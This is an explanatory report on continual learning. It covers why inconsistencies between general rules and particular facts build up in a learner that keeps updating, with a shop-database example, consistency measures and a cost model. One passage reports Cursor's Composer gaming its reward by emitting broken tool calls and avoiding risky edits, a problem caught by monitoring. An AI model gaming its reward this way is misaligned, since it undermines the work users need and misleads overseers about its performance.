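# Continual learning without a train-then-deploy split: why inconsistencies build up between levels of abstraction

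## Learning that does not stop at deployment

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems whose knowledge keeps changing while people use them. Most AI systems instead have a train-then-deploy split. Developers train a model on a large body of data by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. They then test the model, freeze its weights and release it, after which using the model does not change them.

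Reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from rewards, has long separated training from deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this approach "train-then-fix", because developers retrain the agent only once its performance has degraded. Their examples include TD-Gammon at backgammon, AlphaGo at Go, and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. In their view, these systems succeeded because their surroundings did not change or were easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too short for the world to change. The approach is enough for some problems, such as checkers, where a program that has provably solved the game gains nothing from further play.

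Freezing a system also determines how its knowledge is kept correct. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says that people correct large language models (the text-generating models behind today's chat assistants) in the last stages of training and then freeze them. A system that keeps learning is never frozen, so its developers have no finished version to approve. For Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, even the separation between training and testing disappears, because all past experience counts as training and all future experience as testing.

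### The learner as a state and an update

Let s(t) stand for everything the learner carries forward at step t, and let "experience" stand for what it then observes, does and gets back. One step of learning is

s(t+1) = U(s(t), experience)

where U is the update rule. In a frozen model U simply returns the old state. In a continual learner it returns a changed one, and this creates a loop: the experience depends on the learner's actions, and those actions depended on s(t). What the system knows today is therefore partly the product of yesterday's use, including yesterday's mistakes.

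In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe an agent in much the same way, with an internal state that corresponds to a network's parameters and an update function that corresponds to its learning rule. Elelimy and colleagues instead start from a rule that takes in the whole history of actions and observations, so it can always go back to the raw record. U has only the present state and the newest experience to work with, so it cannot go back to an episode that the learner did not store, even where a general lesson from that episode survives.

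### Where the state sits

In a system built around a language model, s has three parts: the weights, the written memory and the running context.

The weights store skills and facts mixed together across billions of numbers. A change to them lasts until a later change overwrites it, and it can affect any answer without the system having to look anything up. Only someone with a copy of the weights can examine them, and even that person cannot read off a list of beliefs. In practice, people infer what the model knows from its answers to questions.

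Written memory is text or data that the system stores outside its weights and can add to, edit and read back. A coding agent might note that a project's tests need a certain setting, or that an approach failed last week. Such a note can last for months, until a person or the agent deletes it, and a user with access to the file can read and correct it. Some research systems store numerical vectors instead of text, which are about as opaque as weights. The weakness of written memory is that a note has no effect until the system finds it and loads it into the context, and a large memory may contain many notes that are rarely loaded.

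The running context is the text the model processes during a session, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and the files it has opened. Anyone with the full transcript can read it. It normally disappears when the session ends, so it is a lasting state only if the session runs indefinitely or the system carries a summary of it into the next session. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, acknowledges that new context changes a model's state. Sutton thinks the model still lacks the formation of new concepts, which took place in the weights during training and then stopped.

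The same fact can be stored in all three places. After a company renames a product, for example, the weights may still hold the old name, while a memory note has the new one and a document in the context uses both. The equation doesn't require the three to agree, because an update may change one part of s and leave the others unchanged.

### A crowded vocabulary

Researchers have many names for this kind of learning and use them loosely. *Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger et al., 2019) tries to clarify them. "Lifelong", "continual", "perpetual" and "never-ending" learning all concern a learner that meets an unknown number of tasks one after another. Such learning has no final task, but it need not be continuous. Many lifelong learners treat each task as finished before they start the next, and train on it in a single offline session. One perpetual learner discussed in the paper learns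 only when it encounters an inconsistency, an anomaly or a surprise, and otherwise applies what it has already learned.

"Online" and "incremental" describe how data reaches the learner and how much of the old data it may consult again. In offline, or batch, learning, all the data is available on demand. In the strictest incremental case, the learner must revise its model using only that model and one new item, which is U in its barest form. There is a continuum between these extremes. A system can therefore be lifelong without being online, if new tasks keep coming and it learns each one from a complete batch. A program that learns one game move by move and then stops is only online.

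Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual learning problems from continual learning methods. They adopt David Abel and colleagues' definition, under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. A problem can meet this definition whether or not existing methods handle it well. The term "continual learner" is most useful when applied to any system whose lasting state keeps changing through experience while it is in use. That state can be weights or written memory, and the updates can be frequent or rare.

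### Why the knowledge stays incomplete

Two arguments from quite different areas of the field suggest that a continual learner will not reach a complete and correct picture of its surroundings and run out of things to learn.

The older one comes from the computer scientist Pei Wang, who defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He treats this insufficiency as normal rather than temporary. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, every concrete system has hardware with limited storage and processing speed. The system does not control what happens around it, and it cannot know when a new goal will arise or how quickly it will have to respond. Wang offers this as a working definition that sets a goal for research, and many in the field prefer others. The limits on hardware and time exist whether or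 not one accepts them as part of what intelligence means.

Thórisson, Wang and colleagues base their notion of cumulative learning on this assumption. A cumulative learner keeps one unified body of knowledge and works each new piece of information into it, whether or not it agrees with what the learner already knows. The learner replaces knowledge that has proved less correct or less useful, generalises where possible, and forgets what matters least, since a system that cannot forget will eventually run out of memory or become too slow. It also has to unify its knowledge often, relative to its lifetime. The paper distinguishes the rate at which a learner can accept information from the rate at which it can integrate it. When acceptance is faster, the learner accumulates knowledge that it has stored but not yet reconciled with the rest. The paper offers a definition and some argument but no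 experiment, and its two partial examples, NARS and AERA, are the authors' own systems.

The second argument is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in a short 2024 paper. They hold that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can represent the world fully, so each has to rely on approximations, which Sutton says in the Sequoia Capital interview he expects to be severe. A good approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in, so it has to change when the agent moves on. Elelimy and colleagues point out that this would be true even in a world whose laws never changed, because an agent that can represent only a small part of the world will still see unpredictable change.

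Behdin and colleagues list what this means for a deployed agent. Its actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system shifts the tastes it is supposed to predict. Seasons, wear and regulation also change its surroundings. The people in charge may revise the goals, and events occur that no finite training phase contained.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that no model can become large enough for the world, however much capacity grows, because an agent is part of its environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, including an agent, which occupies only a finite patch of it. They prove that the agent's capacity limits what they call interactivity, roughly the degree to which its behaviour can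 grow more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning does worse on this measure than it could.

The result depends on the measure, however. An agent with a narrow and fixed job, such as the checkers program, can stop learning without loss, and how many real jobs resemble checkers is an empirical question. Continued learning is also difficult with present methods. When Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks to pursue interactivity on a synthetic task, deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, had difficulty sustaining it. Simpler linear networks did better as their capacity grew.

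### Stability and plasticity

Knowledge can be incomplete without being contradictory, but a learner with incomplete knowledge has to keep revising it. Researchers call the ability to learn new things plasticity and the ability to keep old ones stability, and improving one often weakens the other. A frozen model has complete stability and no plasticity, while a network that adjusts fully to each new example may lose earlier abilities altogether, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Thórisson and colleagues mention two common workarounds, which are freezing what the network learned on earlier tasks and rehearsing old tasks alongside new ones. Both run into limits of space and time, which the learner is already short of. Written memory changes the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because adding a note leaves all the others intact, including the outdated one it should replace.

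### What deployed systems do

As of late 2026, written memory is common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a file of standing notes called CLAUDE.md and skill files, which contain instructions for recurring tasks. The code editor Cursor has user rules, and chat assistants keep notes on their users. People write much of this text, though, and a rule that a user types in is closer to configuration than to learning, unlike a note in which the agent itself records what worked after several failed attempts.

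Sutton complained that once a language model is in use, "the weights never change", and this is still generally true. Behdin and colleagues note that most providers train on static datasets and release a new model every few months. As of mid-2026, using Claude Code did not automatically change its model's weights.

The clearest exceptions among language models come from Cursor. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues put the time from releasing one version to collecting the data for the next at one and a half to two hours. They cite a 28% higher acceptance rate with 21% fewer suggestions. Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues dated 26 March 2026, describes the procedure.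 Cursor puts a version of the model into service, turns billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions into reward signals, and uses these to adjust all the weights. It then runs the new version against its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In the company's own comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

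This shortens the split between training and deployment but does not remove it. Each version stays fixed while people use it, and updates come from the pooled data of many users. Javed objects that someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. However, large batches are useful because an update from a single example tends to damage what the model already knew. Jackson and colleagues also find that without large batches, the training signal is too noisy to show progress.

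Composer does still learn from use, and this has already gone wrong in small ways. It began to produce broken tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or run a command) on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken calls from the training data and so never penalised them. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

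The practice is a few years older outside language models. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an algorithm that assigns drivers to riders and updates itself from the outcomes. Behdin and colleagues report that it added over $30 million in annual revenue, and that the Lyft team admitted it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

Research on language models is moving in the same direction. *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, in Search Engine Journal, reports that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research published a method on 27 October 2026 that gives a model scheduled periods of "sleep". Between these periods, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. During sleep, it stops taking input, transfers that information to previously dormant parameters, and trains on examples it generates itself.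 In a test on a sequence of unfamiliar languages, a model using the method lost almost nothing of the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with standard fine-tuning forgot them. The method is still research and is not used in any product.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November 2026 in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors did without the training step and let an open model of 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. In one series of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but ten days later there was no known independent replication. Every session also started from the same original weights, s(0), and stopped at s(1), so the gains did not build on one another.

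## What counts as an inconsistency between levels of abstraction

When a learner's updates build on one another, a new update can introduce a claim that conflicts with one from an earlier update. The conflict is easy to miss if the two claims are at different levels of abstraction, meaning that one is much more general than the other.

### The shop database

Suppose an agent answers questions about a shop by querying its database. It starts with electronics and finds a pair of headphones with a stored price of 1999. The headphones plainly do not cost two thousand dollars, so the agent infers that electronics prices are in cents. The price column has the same name in every product table, so the agent assumes that all prices in the database are in cents and adds a note to divide by 100 before summing. Some days later it looks up a novel, finds a price of 24.99 and records that book prices are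 in dollars, but it does not change its other notes.

| Level | After the electronics query | After the book query |
|---|---|---|
| K(1), episodes | Headphones: stored price 1999 | Also: novel, stored price 24.99 |
| K(2), facts | Electronics prices are in cents | Also: book prices are in dollars |
| K(3), rules | Prices in this database are in cents | Unchanged |
| K(4), strategies | Divide by 100 before summing | Unchanged |

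A user now asks what the headphones and the novel cost together. The agent adds 1999 and 24.99, divides by 100 and answers $20.24. The correct total is $44.98, and the agent already had the fact it needed in memory.

The mixed units come from a database built to test agents in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), with books replacing the original office products and musical instruments. Partial updates happen in practice too. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on written memory for agents, describes an agent whose memory records that it is in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observes that it is in a kitchen and that the pot is empty. The next memory update corrects the room but not the pot's contents.

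The design of some systems makes partial updates more likely. *AMA* (2026) instructs its memory-editing component to change only entries about the same entity or event as the new input. This protects unrelated memories from careless edits, but under this rule a book price would arguably not justify changing a note about the whole database.

### The definition for written knowledge

This report uses four levels partly for convenience. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) also uses four types of knowledge but divides them differently, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a continuum from remembered events to general facts.

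Any conflict between levels depends on links, statements that connect claims of different generality. Two links in the example are that book prices are prices in this database, and that no stored price is in both cents and dollars. A strategy is an instruction and cannot be true or false, so it needs its own link. The strategy's link in the example is that dividing by 100 gives a correct total in dollars only if every price in the sum is in cents.

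Let L stand for the links, and call a set of claims consistent if they could all be true together. The agent's knowledge has a cross-level inconsistency when

each K(i) is consistent, but K(1) ∪ K(2) ∪ K(3) ∪ K(4) ∪ L is not.

The two facts in K(2) are compatible because they concern different products, and K(3) contains only one rule. Someone who checked the agent's notes one level at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. But taken together, the notes imply that the novel's price is in both cents and dollars.

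Knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts that a program can reason over, have a two-level version of the same problem. In *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025) distinguish general axioms from assertions about individuals, and note that each part can be consistent by itself while the combination is not. In their example, the axioms are that robots are equipment, that no equipment is a person, and that only equipment can belong to anyone. An extraction error then adds the assertion that Bob, a person, belongs to Robby, a robot, which implies that Bob is equipment and so contradicts the axiom that no equipment is a person.

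Nentidis and colleagues call a minimal set of conflicting statements an explanation. If any one statement is removed, the rest can all be true. In the shop example, one explanation contains the rule about cents, the fact about books, the stored price of the novel and the first two links. Explanations also help when a single level contradicts itself as well, because a conflict can then be classed as cross-level if its explanation includes claims from more than one level.

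Multi-context systems, a formalism from logic-based AI, extend the idea to any number of parts. Each "context" is a knowledge base with its own logic, and "bridge rules" carry conclusions from one context to another. *Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) assumes that every context is consistent when no bridge rule applies, so conflicts can arise only through the bridge rules. *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011) therefore looks for the fault in those rules. The shop database is different, because its links are true and the fault lies in the rule about cents. A closer parallel comes from software engineering, where *An Institutional Framework for Heterogeneous Formal Development in UML* (2014) separates "horizontal" checks within the requirements or the design from "vertical" checks between the two.

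### The definition for networks

Since nobody can read K(1) to K(4) off a network's weights, researchers compare its answers with constraints that they have written down, such as "if x is a robin, then x is a bird". Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, measure inconsistency as

τ = (constraints whose condition the network affirms but whose conclusion it does not) / (constraints whose condition it affirms).

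For example, a network might be tested on three constraints: robins are birds, robins lay eggs, and birds have wings. If it classifies x as a robin that lays eggs but not as a bird, it breaks the constraint that robins are birds and satisfies the one about eggs. The constraint about wings doesn't apply because the network didn't classify x as a bird. One of the two applicable constraints is broken, so τ is 1/2.

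The measure comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which also gives a version that divides by all the examples. A model can do well on that version just by rarely affirming a condition. The paper tested models on judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If P implies H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. A model based on BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored about 90% on a standard test of these judgements but broke this constraint in about 46% of the cases where it applied. High accuracy on single questions is therefore weak evidence of consistency across them. These conflicts are between claims at the same level, whereas constraints such as the one about robins and birds connect claims at different levels.

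Some measures combine consistency with accuracy. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) uses "hierarchical consistency", which gives credit only if a model answers correctly about an item and every broader category above it. A network that classified a robin as a trout, and consistently assigned it the properties of a trout, would have a τ of zero but fail this test.

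τ is limited by its list of constraints, which covers only the conflicts that somebody thought to write down and includes some constraints that are not strictly true. Kassner and colleagues give "dogs have tails" a weight below 1 and acknowledge that implications of this kind do not hold for every entity.

### Incomplete, false, stale and forgotten

An agent that has seen only electronics prices, and has drawn no wider rule from them, does not know how the shop stores book prices. Its knowledge is incomplete but consistent. It can answer the question about the novel by running one more query.

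An error is a mismatch between a claim and the world. If the agent had taken 1999 to be in dollars, it might have concluded that all prices are in dollars and that it could sum them directly. Those claims agree at every level, but they wrongly imply that the headphones cost $1,999. An agent needs fresh evidence to find an error like this. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent records seeing a sheep on a hillside, later enlarges the original image, finds that the animal is a wolf, and corrects the note.

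The rule about cents was also wrong from the start, because the shop's book prices were always in dollars. Yet the agent's knowledge was consistent until it learned something true about books. An update can therefore leave a learner better informed but less consistent. The agent could also restore consistency by wrongly deciding that book prices are in cents and that the novel costs 25 cents, which would leave it less well informed. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers methods for making a model's answers agree with one another, but reports no effective way to make them agree with reality at the same time.

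A stale belief was true when the agent learned it. Midway through the task that Asawa and colleagues designed, the shop adds a new column with updated electronics prices and keeps the old one. Queries to the old column still run, so an agent that doesn't know about the new column will go on reporting old prices. Its beliefs are stale but consistent with one another. The conflict begins when it learns of the change and keeps relying on the old column.

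*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs that a later observation invalidates without anyone explicitly withdrawing them. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The two statements conflict only given the general knowledge that people with broken legs do not cycle, which serves as the link between them.

Forgetting is the loss of something the learner once had. If the agent drops its note on electronics while shortening its memory file, it has to work out the unit again. In a written memory, losing a plain claim cannot create a conflict and may end one. An agent that lost the fact about books would have consistent notes again but would go on to misprice every book. In the *KEEPER* example, the false claim about the pot survived several updates, became ambiguous and then disappeared, which the paper does not count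 as a correction. Networks are different because they usually give some answer to any question. A network that has forgotten that robins are birds may start to answer that they are not, so its forgetting appears as a broken constraint.

### Where the definition is harder to apply

People usually mean "birds fly" as a default, a rule that holds in normal cases and allows exceptions, so it is consistent with "penguins do not fly." The two would be inconsistent if "birds fly" meant that every bird flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes this kind of reasoning as drawing conclusions tentatively and reserving the right to retract them. In Ray Reiter's logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* discusses, a default permits a conclusion as long as it is consistent with what one knows. We can conclude that Tweety the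 bird flies until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Antoniou gives the example of German law, which usually expels foreigners who commit crimes but makes an exception for political refugees.

The missing qualification is "normally", or "unless there is evidence to the contrary". With it, the rule in the shop becomes "prices are in cents unless there is evidence of another unit", and the fact about books keeps the agent from concluding that book prices are in cents. There is then no inconsistency, provided the agent builds the same exception into its strategy.

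Almost any failed rule can be saved by treating it as a default with exceptions, but the result may be consistent and still useless. In the database of Asawa and colleagues, two of the three product groups have prices in dollars, so a default of cents would be wrong for most products. Vaguer rules are even harder to contradict. For example, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) criticises as over-general the lesson that changing a substance's state may require a heat source.

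A written note seldom shows whether its author meant a strict rule or a default, and a language model may not interpret it consistently as either. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested seven medium-sized open models on generalisations such as "Birds fly". They checked whether the models still agreed with statements they had accepted after a further sentence was added. After an exception such as "Penguins don't fly", agreement fell in all seven models, and on one of the two datasets it fell to zero in four of them, which is consistent with a strict reading. Agreement also fell after "Owls fly", which supports the rule, and after "Lions have manes", which is irrelevant to it, and neither reading explains those drops. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

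Claims that are true at different times conflict only if they lack dates. "Current electronics prices are in the old column" was true before the shop changed its database, and "current electronics prices are in the new column" has been true since. Huang and Ma give an example of a claim that states when it applies, beginning "in schema version 1". Databases commonly keep an outdated entry and mark it as superseded. *MoM* (2026) argues that this is harder for an agent, partly because a fallible language model has to recognise which notes concern the same thing. Higher levels need dates too, because if the agent dates its facts but not the strategy it drew from them, the strategy still conflicts with the current facts.

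Claims that seem to conflict can also both be true if they apply to different contexts. Two shops can store prices in different units, and an agent that serves both has no inconsistency if each note names its shop. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer's preference that applies to one module of a program, which a coding agent may wrongly extend to the rest. Huang and Ma define two claims as contradictory if their scopes overlap and they cannot both be true. An agent can resolve a conflict by limiting claims to separate contexts, but only if their scopes don't overlap. The shop rule about "prices in this database" covers books, so it still conflicts with the fact about them. Adding the word "electronics" removes the conflict, but the rule then only repeats the fact that the agent started from. A true claim at the higher level would be that units differ between product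 groups.

The remaining case is a rule that is false but never used. Suppose that after recording the fact about books, the agent receives questions only about electronics. Its answers are all correct, but its notes are still inconsistent, because the definition for written knowledge concerns what the notes contain, not how often the agent relies on them. Restricting the rule to electronics would again remove the inconsistency.

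If the shop had no books, the rule and the fact about books could both be true, because no price would fall under both. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) calls a general theory incoherent, as distinct from inconsistent, if it contains a concept that can have no instances. "Book price" would be such a concept, and the theory would become inconsistent as soon as the shop got its first book.

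For a network, the result depends on which questions are asked. If nobody asks about robins, no constraint about robins enters τ, and the measure may be zero for a network that would break many constraints if asked a wider range of questions. An undetected inconsistency is a conflict in the learner's knowledge that no check has yet found, and a run of correct answers about headphones does nothing to rule one out.

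## The argument that inconsistencies accumulate

The conflict in the shop database came from one update that added a fact and left a rule and a strategy alone. A continual learner may make thousands of updates, and a general argument suggests that conflicts of this kind will build up:

1. General claims depend on particular ones, and particular claims depend on general ones.
2. Each update changes only part of what the learner knows.
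3. Checking all of the learner's knowledge after every update costs more than the learner can afford.
4. New input keeps arriving, and some of it is wrong or will soon be out of date.

Therefore conflicts enter the learner's knowledge faster than it finds them, unless something else removes them.

Premise 1 is mainly logical. Premises 2 and 4 are empirical because they depend on how a given system learns and on its environment. Premise 3 is partly mathematical and partly depends on the resources that checks need in practice. The word "faster" in the conclusion needs separate support, because the premises show only that conflicts can enter and that some will go undetected.

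### Why an update leaves conflicts behind

In the shop, the rule that prices are in cents rested on one pair of headphones. Facts can also depend on rules. An agent that already has the rule will read a stored price of 2500 as $25 and may save that as a new fact. Human memory seems to work in both directions too. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes "constructive" accounts in psychology, in which people store a few fragments of an event and later use their general knowledge to work out what must have happened.

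A learner that stores only raw episodes, and never writes down a general claim, can still contradict itself, because it has to generalise afresh for each question. *Typical models* (2011), a paper on forming beliefs that are likely to be true, calls a reasoner "oblivious" if it answers each query without considering its earlier answers. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely suppliers sent a parcel. Asked whether supplier A sent it, an oblivious reasoner says no, which is probably right. It says no to B and C for the same reason, but the three answers cannot all be true. A reasoner that consulted its earlier answers would say yes to C, which is at least consistent, but tracking every earlier answer generally takes more time.

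The second premise goes against the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a field of force, in which a conflict with experience at the edge causes readjustments in the interior. Cherniak replies that real beliefs do not readjust themselves like this. At least ten years before Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. In Cherniak's explanation, they had filed the first fact under unwanted contamination and the second under microbiological theory.

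His model of memory has a small working part, which holds about six items, and a vast long-term store. People can compare beliefs or draw conclusions from them only in the working part. Beliefs in the long-term store are practically inert, and he lists the "accumulation of unrecognized inconsistencies" as one result. An agent's written notes are also inert until it loads them.

The microbiologists only missed an inference, but *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek, 2024) shows how a missed inference can lead to a contradiction. Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he has not put the two together. When he wonders whether he is free on Wednesday evening, he looks in his diary, finds nothing there and concludes that he is. His beliefs are now inconsistent, although he did nothing careless. Hoek concludes that limits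 on deduction inevitably leave a believer open to inconsistency. This argument doesn't establish how often inconsistency happens, but researchers can measure that in neural networks by changing one fact in the weights and then asking about its consequences.

### What a complete check costs

The most direct way to test a set of claims for consistency is a truth table. One lists the atomic propositions, the simplest statements the claims contain, writes out every combination of true and false, and looks for a row in which all the claims hold. With n atomic propositions there are 2ⁿ rows, so each additional proposition doubles the worst-case time. *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, 2004) calculates that for 100 propositions, at a millionth of a second per row, the worst case would take more than 40 quadrillion years.

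Cherniak published a similar estimate in 1986. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, someone with 140 logically independent beliefs has about 1.4 tredecillion pairs of beliefs to check. A truth table for 140 beliefs does have that many rows (2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴²), but "pairs" must be a slip, since 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.

A cleverer method than a truth table might be much faster, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method is fast in every case. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. Deciding whether propositional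 claims are consistent is in NP, because a computer given the right row of the truth table can quickly confirm that it makes every claim true.

The problem is also NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for checking consistency would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists think P and NP differ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as a famous conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

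NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easier. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve problems with many thousands of propositions, because practical problems tend to have structure they can exploit. If every claim has the form "if A and B, then C", or rules out a combination such as A and B together, the time needed to check the claims for consistency grows only in proportion to their total length. Many of an agent's rules would fit one of these forms.

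But a solver can't process the sentences in a memory file. A language model would have to translate them into formulas or compare them directly, and it can make mistakes either way. General claims add more work, because even with a fixed list of products, "all book prices are in dollars" becomes one claim per book. If there is no limit on the things a claim may be about, logicians have proved that no algorithm can decide consistency in every case.

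*Embedded Agency* (2019) is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It concludes, more broadly, that any beliefs about logic that a computer can work out must omit something, because "the tree of logical implications will grow larger than any container". One response is to limit the depth of reasoning. In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018), level 0 contains only what the knowledge base states outright, and each higher level adds the conclusions that follow from one more round of trying out the possible values of some term. A learner could look for conflicts up to the highest level its computing resources allow, but it would miss those that need deeper reasoning.

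A learner that compares its notes directly doesn't need a truth table, but it still has many combinations to check. A memory of 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Checking the pairs is not enough, because some conflicts appear only among three or more claims. Johnson-Laird and colleagues give an example that recalls the Chernobyl accident: (1) if the reactor is intact, it is safe; (2) if it is safe, there is no graphite outside it; (3) the reactor is intact and there is some graphite outside it. Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not.

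### A small model of the stock of conflicts

An incomplete check still finds some conflicts, so the size of the problem depends on how quickly they enter and how quickly the learner finds them. The following model is this report's own illustration. Let N(t) be the number of undetected conflicts after t updates. Each update brings in v new conflicts on average, and during each update the learner has a chance d of finding and repairing any given old one. On average, then,

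N(t+1) = N(t) + v − d·N(t).

A learner that starts with no conflicts finds few at first because few exist. As the number of conflicts, N, grows, the learner finds more, until it removes them as fast as new ones enter. At that point d·N = v, so N settles at v/d. "Accumulate" here means that N rises to this level, which may be low or high.

Now suppose that the learner can afford to check 5,000 pairs of claims per update and picks them at random.

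| Claims in memory | Pairs | Chance d of finding a given conflict | Settling level | Updates to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 0.01 | 100v | about 70 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 0.0001 | 10,000v | about 6,900 |

If one update in ten introduces a conflict, v is 0.1, and the number of conflicts settles at 10 in the smaller memory and 1,000 in the larger one. The larger memory has ten times as many claims but a hundred times as many conflicts, so its average claim is involved in ten times as many conflicts.

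The model assumes that every conflict lies within a single pair, that checking a pair always reveals any conflict in it, and that a repair never creates a new conflict. It also holds v and the size of the memory fixed. Several of these assumptions favor the learner. In a memory ten times larger, a new claim has ten times as many old claims to conflict with. If the chance of conflict with each one stays the same, v also rises tenfold and the settling level rises a thousandfold. If every update adds a claim while the budget stays at 5,000 pairs, d keeps falling and the stock never settles. The assumption that the learner picks pairs at random works against it, because almost any sensible way of choosing them would do better.

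### Expert systems and ageing software

Rule-based expert systems are a historical case where people did the updating. These programs, popular with companies in the 1980s, applied large sets of if-then rules that engineers had gathered from specialists. One of the best known was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began in the late 1970s for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. It worked out which components a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. XCON started with several hundred rules and had more than 10,000 by the end of the 1980s.

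Digital kept bringing out new products, so the engineers had to keep revising the rules. Each revision touched only a few rules, but the rules interacted through the facts they read and wrote. A new rule could apply in a situation that an older one already covered, or change a fact that another rule relied on. Engineers had to think through these interactions before they could trust a change, and maintenance continued to take a lot of work. Digital eventually adopted a stricter way of organising the rules to make them easier to maintain.

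This only partly supports the argument. High maintenance costs suggest that rules interacted and went out of date, but they don't show how many contradictions went unnoticed. XCON also remained useful for years, so an owner who pays for enough repair can keep a large, changing set of rules working.

Software written by today's coding agents faces the same changing world. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that developers test a program against a model of its surroundings, and that the model's assumptions can stop being true. Their example is a program for a graphics processor that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it too little memory. They argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that such a model is complete, so developers can only keep narrowing the gap between the model and the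 world. This gap becomes a contradiction if a learner records the change in only some of the places it affects.

### Wider updates and narrower checks

A good generaliser could make the second premise harmless by changing many claims at once. If the shop agent stored each product group's unit in one place and worked out everything else from it, correcting the unit would also correct the totals. The cumulative learner that Thórisson and colleagues describe would work this way. They consider a learner better if it can use less directly related information to improve its existing knowledge.

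But wide updates can also spread mistakes, as the shop agent's rule about cents did. To change only the right claims, a learner has to know which claims depend on the new one, and a learner that makes partial updates lacks this knowledge. Thórisson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the effect of a new task on earlier ones in machine learning was typically "extremely negative". Tests would have to show whether a newer system does better, and a good result would weaken the argument that inconsistencies accumulate in that system.

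A stronger objection to the third premise is that the learner doesn't need to check everything. If its knowledge was consistent before an update that adds a claim, any new conflict must involve the new claim. Adding a claim to a memory of 1,000 claims creates only 1,000 new pairs, well within the budget of 5,000 checks. In a memory of 10,000 claims, the budget covers half of the new pairs, so a learner whose checks never failed would catch half of the two-claim conflicts as they entered. The other half would remain permanently unless the learner set aside some checks for old claims. Triples require many more checks, since a new claim forms 499,500 of them with 1,000 old claims.

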